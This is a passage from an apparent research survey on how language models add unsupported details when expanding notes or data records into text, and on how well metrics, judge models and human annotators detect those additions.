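The method identifies each omitted fact, but for additions it gives only one verdict on the whole text. For the email to Dana, it should show that something is unsupported, but not whether that is "quarterly", "vendor's" or all five additions. It can also flag reasonable paraphrases, as when the entailment model rejected "cheap" for a restaurant whose price range was "less than £20".

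An earlier metric, PARENT, relied on word overlap. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, designed it for datasets such as WikiBio, whose human-written reference texts often go beyond the table. Metrics that compare a generated text only with the reference reward the wrong things in such cases. One table describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer born in Seattle. The reference calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table doesn't mention. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with the reference, gave these scores to two possible outputs:

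| Output after the name and dates | BLEU | PARENT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| "was a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU scores the false sentence higher because it is more similar to the reference. PARENT also compares the output with the table. In simplified form, its precision score gives a phrase g a credit of 1 if g is in the reference, and otherwise w(g), the estimated probability that the table entails g. The simplest estimate of w(g) is the share of the phrase's words that appear in the table.

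For recall, PARENT weights the reference's phrases by how well the table supports them, so leaving out Silkworm lowers an output's score only slightly. It also measures how much of each table entry appears in the output in the same word order. It combines these two recall scores, then combines the result with precision to get the final score.

PARENT has two weaknesses for this purpose. It accepts any phrase from the reference, on the assumption that a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" by chance, but a current model might produce the name from its training data. PARENT's simple entailment estimates also don't handle paraphrase well. If the four notes for the email to Dana were table entries, "report late" and "sorry" would each score 1. "Maybe Friday" would score 1/2 because one of its two words is missing, and "data problem" would score 1/2 only because the email has the words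 in the opposite order. The average is 0.75, the same as the note coverage found by hand, but half of the penalty is for a harmless rewording.

Judge models can now make the same comparisons by meaning. In Pradeep and colleagues' method, a fact can count as present even if the answer shares no words with it. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to compare short descriptions of groups of user prompts with the prompts themselves, in both directions. One score is the percentage of a description's information that a prompt supports, and the other is the percentage of the prompt's important information that the description retains. The second score is necessary because a description as vague as "Solving a problem" would score very high on the first. These percentages are more informative than Dušek and Kasner's single verdict, but without a list of claims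 they don't show which words are unsupported.

### Embedding distance

A cheaper method compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. For embeddings a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and distance = 1 − similarity

The distance between two texts measures how alike they are, not whether one supports the other. It is the same from the notes to the email as from the email to the notes, so it can't be used to tell additions from omissions or to find where either occurs. An email that blamed a vendor and one that blamed the sender's own database would probably be about equally close to the note "data problem", though the sender might object to only one of them.

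Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *PERSPECTRA* when they used embeddings to find the Reddit comment closest to each of 762 short opinions. In a sample of 100, annotators rated the best matches only 3.31 out of 5 on average for relevance to the topic, and some scored 0.

Recent systems therefore tend to combine embeddings with another check. COMPREHEND uses embeddings to pair similar prompts and a judge model to assess entailment. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores claims by cosine similarity to retrieved documents, but it sets the cut-off using labels from a model that was given the evidence. Embedding distance can identify expansions that differ greatly from their notes, but a small distance is weak evidence that nothing was added.

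### Asking the writer

Even a perfect support rate would measure agreement with the notes, not with the source intent. Suppose the report is quarterly, and the problem was a surprise and caused the delay. The writer might accept those three units along with the two supported ones, but reject the vendor, the inconvenienced team, the Friday deadline and the promise of updates. The writer's acceptance rate would then be 5/9, compared with a strict support rate of 2/9.

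Ratings from outsiders don't show whether the writer meant the added content either. In *PERSPECTRA*, an expansion of "DC has better characters" added Batman, Superman and Wonder Woman, and annotators gave it full marks for fidelity. They were judging whether the expansion kept the original stance, which it did, and not whether the writer had those characters in mind.

A study of what writers intended could recruit people who have a real message to send. They would write their notes, then record what they meant by anything vague, such as how likely delivery by Friday was. They would do this before seeing a draft, because they might otherwise adopt the draft's version as their own. They would then edit the draft until they were willing to send it.

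The researchers would wait until after that to show the writers each addition and strengthened claim, and ask whether they had noticed it and whether they accept it. These are separate questions because a writer can overlook "quarterly" and still be happy with it. The most worrying cases would be additions that the writer left in the final message without noticing and then rejected when asked. The study could report these as a share of all additions, alongside the share that writers accepted.

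*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) provides a precedent for relying on the person who knows the intended meaning. In its manual evaluation, the annotator who helped create the list of expected facts also judged whether each answer contained them, to preserve the original intent.

Showing the additions one at a time should help writers spot problems. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) reports that people checking queries caught 91% of errors when a program broke the queries into simpler blocks, compared with 36% otherwise. But when language models did the checking, finer splitting also made them reject more correct queries. Writers might likewise object to harmless wording when they see it in isolation, so the study should show each addition within its sentence and mix in some wording that the notes support.

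People may also edit differently when they know that someone will examine their edits. This is partly why Zou and colleagues chose not to collect human edits of AI-written reviews. A study of email could reduce the problem by recording edits in people's usual mail program, with their consent, and asking about a random sample of messages only after they had sent them.

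## Evidence from data-to-text generation

In data-to-text generation, additions are easy to identify because the input is a short record in which every fact is explicit. If a phone's record lists only its colours and screen size, but the description says where the phone was made, the model added that detail.

Notes can leave some of the writer's intent unstated, but a data record describing a phone does not, so a checker can count any detail in the output that isn't in the record as an error. Records also seldom contain tentative details such as "maybe Friday", and a model has little reason to make promises when describing a phone. These studies therefore provide evidence mainly about unsupported additions, and much less about strengthened claims or implied commitments. Their prompts also often forbid additions, whereas someone who asks for a full email wants some, so a given model will probably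 add more to notes than to a record.

### Early counts and the "not checkable" category

The best-known counts describe models from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) collected fresh records from public sources so that the models could not have seen the test data in training. The records covered weather, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics and Wikidata entries. Three open seven-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) described 100 test records of each type. The prompt told them to use only facts derivable from the data and not to add any extra information.

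Crowd workers then marked the errors in each text, and GPT-4 did the same separately. The instructions explained the four error categories with a made-up description of a Nokia 3310. The phone's record lists three colours (black, blue and grey) and a display of 320 by 240 pixels.

| Wording in the description | Category | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "produced in Finland" | Not checkable | The record doesn't give a place of production |
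| "320x320 display" | Incorrect | The record gives 320x240 |
| "available in black color" | Misleading | The phone also comes in blue and grey |
| "The data seem to provide only partial information about the phone." | Other | The remark is about the data, not the phone |

"Incorrect" corresponds to a contradicted claim and "not checkable" to an unsupported one, which may still be true. The "misleading" example would pass an entailment test, since the phone does come in black, but a reader will take black to be the only colour.

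Both the crowd workers and GPT-4 found at least one error in more than 80% of the three models' combined outputs. Depending on the model, the rate was 76% to 86% according to the crowd workers and 89% to 94% according to GPT-4. These rates include contradictions and irrelevant remarks, so they do not measure how often the models added information. Incorrect facts were the most common error, at more than two per output.

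But the mix depended heavily on the type of record. Descriptions of Wikidata entries averaged 1.01 not-checkable errors and only 0.11 incorrect facts, so nearly all the contradictions came from the other four types. The Wikidata entries are also by far the shortest records, averaging about 120 tokens, compared with about 3,300 for the weather data. This fits the expectation that short inputs, such as notes, lead to more additions than contradictions.

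Kasner and Dušek noticed a clear case of slot-filling while preparing the test. When a record gave a wind speed without a unit, the models tended to guess one, since a forecast looks wrong without it, so Kasner and Dušek added the units to the records. The equivalent for Dana's email would be to tell the model whose data failed.

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models write overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses. Each model received a record with fields such as parking, WiFi and outdoor seating, plus up to three customer reviews. Two annotators checked each overview, and a third reviewed it if the first two differed considerably. The annotators found unsupported or conflicting content in 4,254 of the 6,198 overviews, or 68.6%. The rate was about 30% for each of the study's other two tasks, question answering and news summarisation.

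The 68.6% figure is an average across models that differed widely. The rate was 26% for GPT-3.5 and 28% for GPT-4, but between 84% and 95% for the four open models, so a user's choice of model already mattered in 2023.

Niu and colleagues divided errors into conflicts with the source and "baseless" information, and labelled each as evident or subtle. Subtle baseless information includes inferred details and sentiments that go beyond the source. Across the three tasks, baseless information was much more common than conflicts.

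Two of their scoring rules raise the error count. They counted details that weren't in the data as errors even if the details might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also counted cases where a model treated a blank field as "no", such as writing that a restaurant has no outdoor seating when that field was blank. Notes leave out far more than business records do, so this second kind of error could matter when models expand them. For example, a model could turn a note that mentions one problem into an email that calls it the only problem.

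### Elaborations that judge models missed

Newer models make different mistakes. Priyanka and colleagues compared two systems on 110 knowledge graphs of one to seven facts each. They fine-tuned T5-large, an older model, on the benchmark's training texts. They gave Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 2026 model with 550 billion parameters, instructions and three worked examples in its prompt.

For each output, one of the researchers answered three questions: whether the graph supported every fact, whether names and values were correct, and whether the relations were correct. The same researcher also listed any facts the output left out.

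| Outputs with the fault, out of 110 | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any faithfulness failure | 14 | 9 |
| Contradiction, or corrupted name or value | 10 | 0 |
| Unsupported elaboration | 3 | 9 |
| At least one fact omitted | 11 | 1 |

(The paper's breakdown accounts for only 13 of T5-large's 14 failures.)

The difference between 14 and 9 failures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), but the types of failure hardly overlap. Nemotron-3-Ultra got every name and relation right in this sample and omitted almost nothing, but it added plausible content that wasn't in the graph. Someone who remembers the garbled output of older systems could easily assume its text is accurate throughout.

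The researchers also gave the three questions to two judge models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Both did well on the older type of error. DeepSeek caught all 10 of T5-large's contradictions and corruptions and 10 of its 11 outputs with omissions, while GLM caught 8 and 9, respectively. But the judges flagged only one of the 12 unsupported elaborations that the two systems had produced between them, even though the judges' instructions included an example of this fault. In the example, a text claimed that a novel was published in English, but the graph gave only the novel's country and one of that country's ethnic groups.

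The judges' results for Nemotron-3-Ultra show that an overall error rate can be misleading. On the benchmark's full test set of 1,862 graphs, DeepSeek found failures in 8.5% of the model's outputs, close to the 8.2% (9 of 110) found by hand. But in the hand-checked sample, only one of the six outputs DeepSeek flagged had a real fault, and both outputs GLM flagged were fine. DeepSeek's overall rate was apparently close only because its false alarms offset the additions it missed, so the rate would be little help to a writer who wants to know which sentence to check.

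On the full test set, the judges did catch some elaborations in which the model had reworded a relation so that it meant more than the graph did. For example, a graph linked a footballer to a team by the relation "club", and the model wrote that the player "plays for" the team, although "club" could also refer to a former team. In other cases, the model changed "largest city" to "county seat" and "language" to "official language". These changes may be easier to catch than freestanding extra facts because the judge can compare the new wording with a particular relation in the graph.

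Only one person did the study's initial annotation. A second researcher settled the disputed cases with the judges' explanations in view, which may have biased those decisions towards the judges. That bias would make the judges look better than they are, as would any additions that everyone missed. The sample of twelve elaborations is also very small, and a standard 95% confidence interval for a detection rate of one in twelve runs from about 1% to 35%. The hand check covered only one prompted model, and the judges ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust judge models on additions, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many they miss.

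### The 2024 benchmark with newer models

Other judge models have also disagreed about additions. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent reran Kasner and Dušek's benchmark with newer models in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026). GPT-5.1, the judge, counted between 0.12 errors per output on Wikidata entries and 1.05 on phones for GPT-4.1. In 2024, crowd workers had found more than one error per output on the Wikidata entries.

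Some of that drop could be due to the change of judge. Song and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat the marking, and compared the two judges' error counts for each output. The counts had a correlation of 0.680 for incorrect facts but only 0.256 for not-checkable claims. The gap is also clear in the 240 outputs that they selected for human checking:

| Passages marked in 240 outputs | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
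| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect fact | 284 | 371 |
| Not checkable | 80 | 25 |

Gemini was the stricter judge of incorrect facts, yet it marked less than a third as many additions. A reported fall in additions may therefore depend on which model counted them. The improvement on Wikidata entries is more credible, because the judges agreed fairly well about additions there (a correlation of 0.748). Additions to a short list of facts are relatively easy to identify, but with thousands of weather readings, a judge has to decide whether "a mild start to the week" is a fair summary or an invention.

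### Disbelieved facts, instructions and examples

A model might also depart from a record because the record conflicts with what it learned in training. Zahraei and colleagues found a large effect like this in summaries of disputed claims. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, looked for it in data-to-text generation. They took over a thousand sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made counterfactual versions, with other real names and values swapped in, and fictional versions, with invented names. Nine open-weight models wrote sentences from these in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language spoken in Germany. A judge model, Kimi K3, scored each output's faithfulness from 1 to 5.

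With Kimi as the judge, the effect was tiny: outputs from counterfactual inputs scored 0.049 points lower than those from matching factual ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs, the difference was 0.177, more than three times as large. Kimi is more credible because its scores were much closer to those of human annotators. If the researchers had relied on DeepSeek, they would have reported a clear effect that came largely from the judge.

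The larger models usually reproduced facts even when they had classified them as wrong. The researchers had asked each model to sort the inputs into factual, counterfactual and fictional. The best model was only 54% accurate, when guessing would give about 33%, so the models may have lacked the information to identify errors in these local facts. But the researchers also grouped the scores by each model's own classification. The large models averaged 4.94 on inputs they classified as factual and 4.92 on those they classified as counterfactual. Only the small models scored much lower on inputs they classified as counterfactual (3.44 against 3.88).

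In one of the exceptions, a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout changed this to the correct year, 1620. A sender would probably welcome that correction if the date was a slip.

Kochelka and colleagues also tried telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and not to correct it, hedge or add a disclaimer. The average score fell by 0.012 points, and nearly half of the outputs were identical to the earlier ones. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.188.

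Such instructions may still help. The original prompt already told the models to use only the facts provided and to keep every date and value exactly as given, and the larger models were scoring close to 5 with it. The experiment tested the effect of adding a further instruction to this strict prompt, but didn't compare a strict instruction with none, which is the more relevant comparison for someone who pastes notes into a chatbot and asks for an email.

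Examples in a prompt can cause additions. Kasner and Dušek tried including a sample description in the prompt, but their models then used names from it in descriptions of unrelated records. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, measured a related effect in LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model that fills in masked text over several passes. Going from no examples to five raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions, from 11.3 to 22.0, but lowered its score for entailment by the table from 0.78 to 0.52.

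LLaDA apparently learned the style of the descriptions from the examples but did not stick to the facts. A drafting tool that shows a model the sender's old emails might have the same problem, with details from an old message turning up in a new one. These were small models, though, and larger ones may handle examples better.

### Model size

The title of a 2025 paper by Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, seems to suggest that larger models make more errors. The paper's main finding is the reverse. The word "exponentially" refers to the shape of the curve that best fitted the results:

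inconsistency = C · e^(βx) + D

Here x is the model's size, D is the level at which inconsistency settles, and C is how far above that level the curve starts. The estimates of β ranged from −1.8 to −0.6, and a negative β means that inconsistency falls as models grow. If x is in billions of parameters and β is −1, inconsistency at three billion parameters exceeds D by e⁻³, or about 5%, of C. This is consistent with what Mahapatra and colleagues found, which was a steep fall up to about three or four billion parameters and little change after that.

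Inconsistency rose with model size on two datasets, E2E and ViGGO (which covers video games), but only when the models always chose high-probability wording instead of sampling. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that this way of generating text may reinforce errors in the training data. That is plausible for E2E, where many training texts omit or add facts. The study tested older models of up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on each dataset, and used only automatic metrics. It didn't test prompting, which is how most people now use models.

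Song and colleagues did prompt their models, and errors also fell as model size increased, though not steadily, across three sizes of Qwen3. The figures are average errors per output, as judged by GPT-5.1.

| Type of record | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikidata entries | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Ice hockey | 1.38 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Weather | 6.10 | 3.37 | 2.53 |
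| Phones | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Health statistics | 2.11 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The 8-billion-parameter model beat the smallest one on every type of record. The largest model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one on three types and worse on two, including Wikidata entries, the type most like notes. In Kochelka and colleagues' study, average faithfulness also rose with model size, with some exceptions, from 3.49 for the smallest model to 4.96 for one with about 120 billion parameters.

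Model size may help more with accuracy than with leaving out extra facts. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked four models for statements about tables, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired", and ran code to check them. At least 99.5% of each model's statements referred only to things in the table. But only 48.7% of those by Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, were accurate, and the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, did best overall. A statement can therefore refer only to things in its source and still be unsupported. For example, "I will send you the finished report by Friday" would pass a check for outside material because the report and Friday are both in the notes.

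Training can also matter more than size. Song and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on descriptions written by a much larger one. This cut its not-checkable errors from 0.53 to 0.05 per output, fewer than the 32-billion-parameter model made with prompting alone. But the small model still often misread the data, making 1.13 incorrect statements per output, compared with 0.14 to 0.50 for the large models in the study.

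Priyanka and colleagues' hand count fits this pattern. The much smaller T5-large, trained on texts that add almost nothing to the graphs they describe, made more factual errors than Nemotron-3-Ultra but fewer elaborations. The differences could be due to size, training or both, and the counts are small. Still, a larger model will probably make fewer factual errors when expanding notes, but there is much less reason to expect it to add less.

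## How well people and models detect additions

A count of additions is only as good as the labels behind it, and both people and judge models often let unsupported material through.

### Overall verdicts hide individual errors

Many benchmarks for checking summaries give each summary a single human label, faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply that rule or accept a summary when most of it is right.

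Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight judge models label every sentence in four benchmarks as supported (1) or unsupported (0). They then combined each summary's labels in two ways. The *minimum* is 1 only if every sentence is supported, and the *mean* is the share of supported sentences. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. Annotators who follow the strict rule should give labels that correlate better with the minimum. If their labels correlate at least as well with the mean, the annotators are probably giving credit for summaries that are mostly right, which Zhang and colleagues call *averaging bias*.

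The mean did better for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. These are the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | Summaries | Minimum | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A judge's mistakes distort the minimum more than the mean, because one false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues calculated that judge error could explain the AggreFact-CNN result if judges mislabelled more than 17.5% of sentences. They checked labels by hand and estimated error rates of 12% to 16%, but the confidence intervals extend past 17.5%. HaluEval has the clearest gap and no such threshold, but its labels don't record an annotator's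 overall impression. Its "faithful" summaries are the original reference summaries, and the rest are hallucinated counterparts.

The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. Outside HaluEval, their reviewer confirmed that 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were errors.

People also miss unsupported claims when they label single sentences. In two datasets with human labels for each sentence, all five judges agreed that 13.9% and 9.8% of the sentences labelled "faithful" contained an unsupported claim. A check of ten such sentences from each dataset confirmed the error in four and five of them. If those small samples are typical, about 5% of the sentences that people passed contain an error that all five judges caught. One sentence added that a disorder was "rare", which the source didn't say.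 Another strengthened a claim, saying that a city will provide land for housing when the source only reported a recommendation to approve the terms.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found similar gaps in another set of human labels. They had a model suggest errors that earlier annotators might have missed, then checked each suggestion by hand. Of 500 summaries labelled consistent, 128 contained errors, and the number of known errors rose by 31%. An annotator who judges the email to Dana as a whole might also pass it as consistent, because it includes the delay, the data problem and the apology.

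### Disagreement about what counts as supported

Even careful annotators can disagree about what a source supports. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues collected 4,000 translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions from older models for SHROOM, a 2024 competition (*SemEval-2024 Task 6*). Five people judged whether each output contained only information that a reference text supported. They were split on 29% to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the dataset. One dispute was over whether "cigarette" implies tobacco. Mickus and colleagues caution that five is a small number of annotators per item, and that a larger group might have been less evenly divided.

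Annotators still disagree in newer datasets. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports agreement of 0.46 among three annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its examples were harder than average, though, because the researchers selected answers likely to contain hallucinations.

Annotators can often tell which cases are doubtful. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement on a similar scale was 0.68 for claims where no annotator reported being unsure and 0.38 where at least one did. Letting annotators mark claims as "unsure" therefore shows which labels to trust less.

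### People and models marking the same errors

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 45 crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. Both highlighted errors in a set of 1,200 machine-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, and assigned each error to one of six categories, including "contradictory" and "not checkable".

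The main agreement score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the highlighted passages overlap. The best model, o3-mini, scored 0.33 against the crowd workers, and the weakest, Llama 3.3, scored 0.18. Ignoring the categories raised these scores to 0.46 and 0.38. The stronger models agreed with the crowd workers about as much as two crowd workers agreed with each other, but that agreement was low. Even when seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts, their agreement with each other averaged only 0.44.

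Some of the researchers then reviewed samples of the highlighted passages. They judged 48% of the models' annotations and 45% of the crowd workers' to be fully correct. Such a review can catch false alarms and wrong categories, but not errors that nobody highlighted.

People do seem to have missed a lot. Across this task and a propaganda-detection task, the model annotations that the reviewers accepted had only a 51% overlap with anything people had highlighted. Models are also far cheaper than crowd workers ($3.60 per 1,000 texts for o3-mini, compared with about $500), so researchers will keep using them as judges despite their errors.

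### Unsupported claims compared with contradictions

These agreement scores combine additions with other errors. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) scored additions separately, using 3,396 short claims about New York Court of Appeals decisions. A quarter of the claims were supported by the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter were unsupported, which the benchmark labels "not found". A model created the contradictions by changing supported claims, for example by reversing the outcome, and the "not found" claims by adding plausible material, such as the length of a criminal sentence or a precedent the decision didn't cite.

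Seven models then received each claim with the full decision. On average, they marked 15.4% of the "not found" claims as supported, but only 4.3% of the contradicted ones.

| Judge model | Contradicted claims marked supported | "Not found" claims marked supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
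| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Llama accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the averages are about 10% and 4%. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no gap, but it also helped build the benchmark, which may have favoured it.

Judges do much worse when the unsupported claim is close to something in the source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested frontier models on legal citations in which the cited case covered the right topic but made a different point. The models accepted these citations 40% to 63% of the time.

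Some judges are too cautious. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 tended to answer "not enough evidence" even when the evidence was there. It marked 35 scientific claims as supported when there was not enough evidence, compared with 179 for Mistral. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) also reports too much caution on informal and scientific material. Whether a judge is too lenient or too cautious therefore depends on both the model and the kind of text.

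### Why plausible additions get through

A judge can catch a contradiction by comparing two statements, such as "affirmed" in the decision and "reversed" in the claim. An addition doesn't conflict with anything in the source, so the judge has to search the whole source and conclude that nothing supports it. The judge may also know or assume that a plausible addition is true.

Demir and Canbaz give an example in which outside knowledge misled models acting as judges. A decision cited a section of the state's traffic law only by number, and the claim described the offence as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The description is accurate, but it isn't in the decision, and models often marked the claim as supported. A lawyer might do the same and treat the statute as agreed context. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also found that models accepted correct facts that were missing from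 the source.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested how judges' knowledge affects their grading by replacing the reference answers they were supposed to grade against. Judges graded less accurately when the new reference conflicted with what they had learned in training, but the loss almost disappeared when it matched.

A judge checking the email to Dana could only assume that a vendor is plausible. The most similar cases in Demir and Canbaz's benchmark are the "not found" claims that added a procedural detail. A model had invented these details, so the judges are unlikely to have recognised them as true, but they still misclassified 19% of those claims on average.

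At least one method detects additions more easily than contradictions. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) trained a small model to hide each word of an output, look for a match in the source, and flag the word if it found no good match. Measured by characters, it caught 76% of obvious additions and 83% of subtle ones, but only 16% of obvious contradictions and 18% of subtle ones. It missed most contradictions because the source contains something very similar to them.

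Only about 40% of the text this detector flagged was actually hallucinated. It did worse on summaries than on answers to questions, catching 50% of the obvious additions and 38% of the subtle ones. In the email to Dana, it would probably flag "vendor's", which has no counterpart in the notes, and miss "by Friday", which closely resembles "maybe Friday".

How well a judge detects additions also depends on its instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 short answers for factual correctness, so a true addition did not count as an error. Most judges agreed with those labels better when the prompt asked whether an answer was correct rather than whether the reference supported it. For expanded notes, the prompt should ask about support, because a judge asked whether the email is "accurate" is unlikely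 to flag "quarterly".

### How missed additions inflate the support rate

Suppose that 20 of 100 claim units are unsupported, and a judge catches five of them without any false alarms. It passes the other 95, so the measured support rate is 95% when the true rate is 80%. In general,

measured support = 1 − ru − f(1 − u)

where u is the share of units that are unsupported, r is the judge's *recall* (the share of unsupported units it flags), and f is the share of supported units it flags by mistake. With a true support rate of 80% and no false alarms, the measured rate depends on recall as follows:

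| Recall on unsupported units | Measured support |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% |
| 75% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 25% | 95% |
| 8% (one in twelve) | 98% |

The last row uses the detection rate from Priyanka and colleagues' hand check of elaborations.

Low recall also makes real differences look smaller. If a better drafting tool cuts the unsupported share from 20% to 10%, support as measured by a judge with 25% recall rises only from 95% to 97.5%. A drop in recall can also create a false improvement. If a new model's additions are more plausible and recall falls from 50% to 25%, measured support rises from 90% to 95% even though the unsupported share is still 20%.

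False alarms can hide missed additions, as apparently happened when DeepSeek judged Nemotron-3-Ultra. If the judge in the first example also flags 15 of the 80 supported units by mistake, measured support is 80%. That figure is correct even though 15 of the judge's 20 flags are wrong and it missed 15 additions.

In a small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the measured rate of added claims depended heavily on the judge. With one judge, two models had nearly equal rates, 0.25 and 0.26. With a stronger judge from the same family, the rates for the same answers were 0.56 and 0.41.

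### Checking the judge

Anyone who reports a support rate from a judge model should therefore also report the judge's recall on additions, measured on a hand-labelled sample. A simple random sample may contain few units that the judge flagged. *GANDR* (2026), on a tool for checking legal answers, avoids this by sampling equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's verdicts. The results then need reweighting to estimate recall for the whole set.

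Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 units and passes 950. Annotators check all 50 flagged units and a random 50 of the passed ones. They find every flag correct, but eight of the 50 passed units (16%) are unsupported. If 16% of all 950 passed units are unsupported, the judge missed about 152 additions. Its recall is then 50/202, or 25%, and about 80% of the 1,000 units are actually supported. Reporting recall as 50/58, or 86%, would be wrong because it counts only the missed additions in the sample.

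Annotators miss a lot, so they should label one claim unit at a time, with the notes beside it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that finding the relevant evidence was the slowest part of annotation, but evidence is easy to find in short notes. Annotators should be able to mark a unit as unsure, and should not see the judge's verdict, which might sway them. They also need to read the whole expansion, because a list of units won't show any claims that the splitting program dropped. This is why the 87.5% recall in *GANDR* is an upper bound.

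Adding more judges doesn't replace testing them. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a majority vote of four judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 80.2%, while the best of the four scored 84.0% alone. A judge for expanded notes also needs to be tested on expanded notes, because results on one kind of text don't carry over reliably to another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) found that one judge's ability to separate supported from unsupported answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 across four datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

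A small sample can expose a serious problem. In the example above, checking 50 passed units gives a 95% confidence interval for true support of about 68% to 87%, which is wide but excludes the judge's figure of 95%.

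## Experiments that expand human-written material

Notes have an author whose meaning a model could get wrong, unlike restaurant records. Some experiments come closer to note expansion by having a model develop something a person wrote and tracing each sentence of the result to its origin. InsightTrace, the dataset used in the peer-review experiment by Zou and colleagues, is the closest to real note expansion.

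### Peer reviews built from a few criticisms

InsightTrace starts from 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 papers, mostly submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The papers date from 2021 or earlier, so the reviewers are unlikely to have used a chatbot. With access to the paper, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 each expanded the few criticisms extracted from a review.

For comparison, the same models polished the human reviews by paraphrasing them in full. GPT-4o judged each sentence of the expanded reviews against the extracted criticisms, and each sentence of the polished reviews against the whole human review.

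| Model and task | Fully inferable | Partly inferable | Not inferable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, expanding | 26.8% | 68.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini, expanding | 22.5% | 70.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek, expanding | 6.8% | 86.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, polishing | 90.6% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemini, polishing | 82.2% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek, polishing | 84.2% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

(Most rows add up to less than 100% because some of the judge's replies were unusable.)

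Most sentences in all three models' expansions started from one of the reviewer's criticisms and went beyond it. DeepSeek did this most, and only about one in 15 of its sentences stayed within the criticisms, compared with more than one in four of GPT-4o's. The judge, GPT-4o, wasn't told which model had written each sentence, but it may still have matched its own phrasing to the source more easily. Longer sentences would also be more likely to fall in the middle column.

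That middle column covers a wide range of additions. If a reviewer wrote "The baselines are weak", one model might add "which makes the gains hard to interpret", and another might add "because they omit two recent methods that perform better". Both additions are partly inferable, but the second is a factual accusation that the reviewer may not believe.

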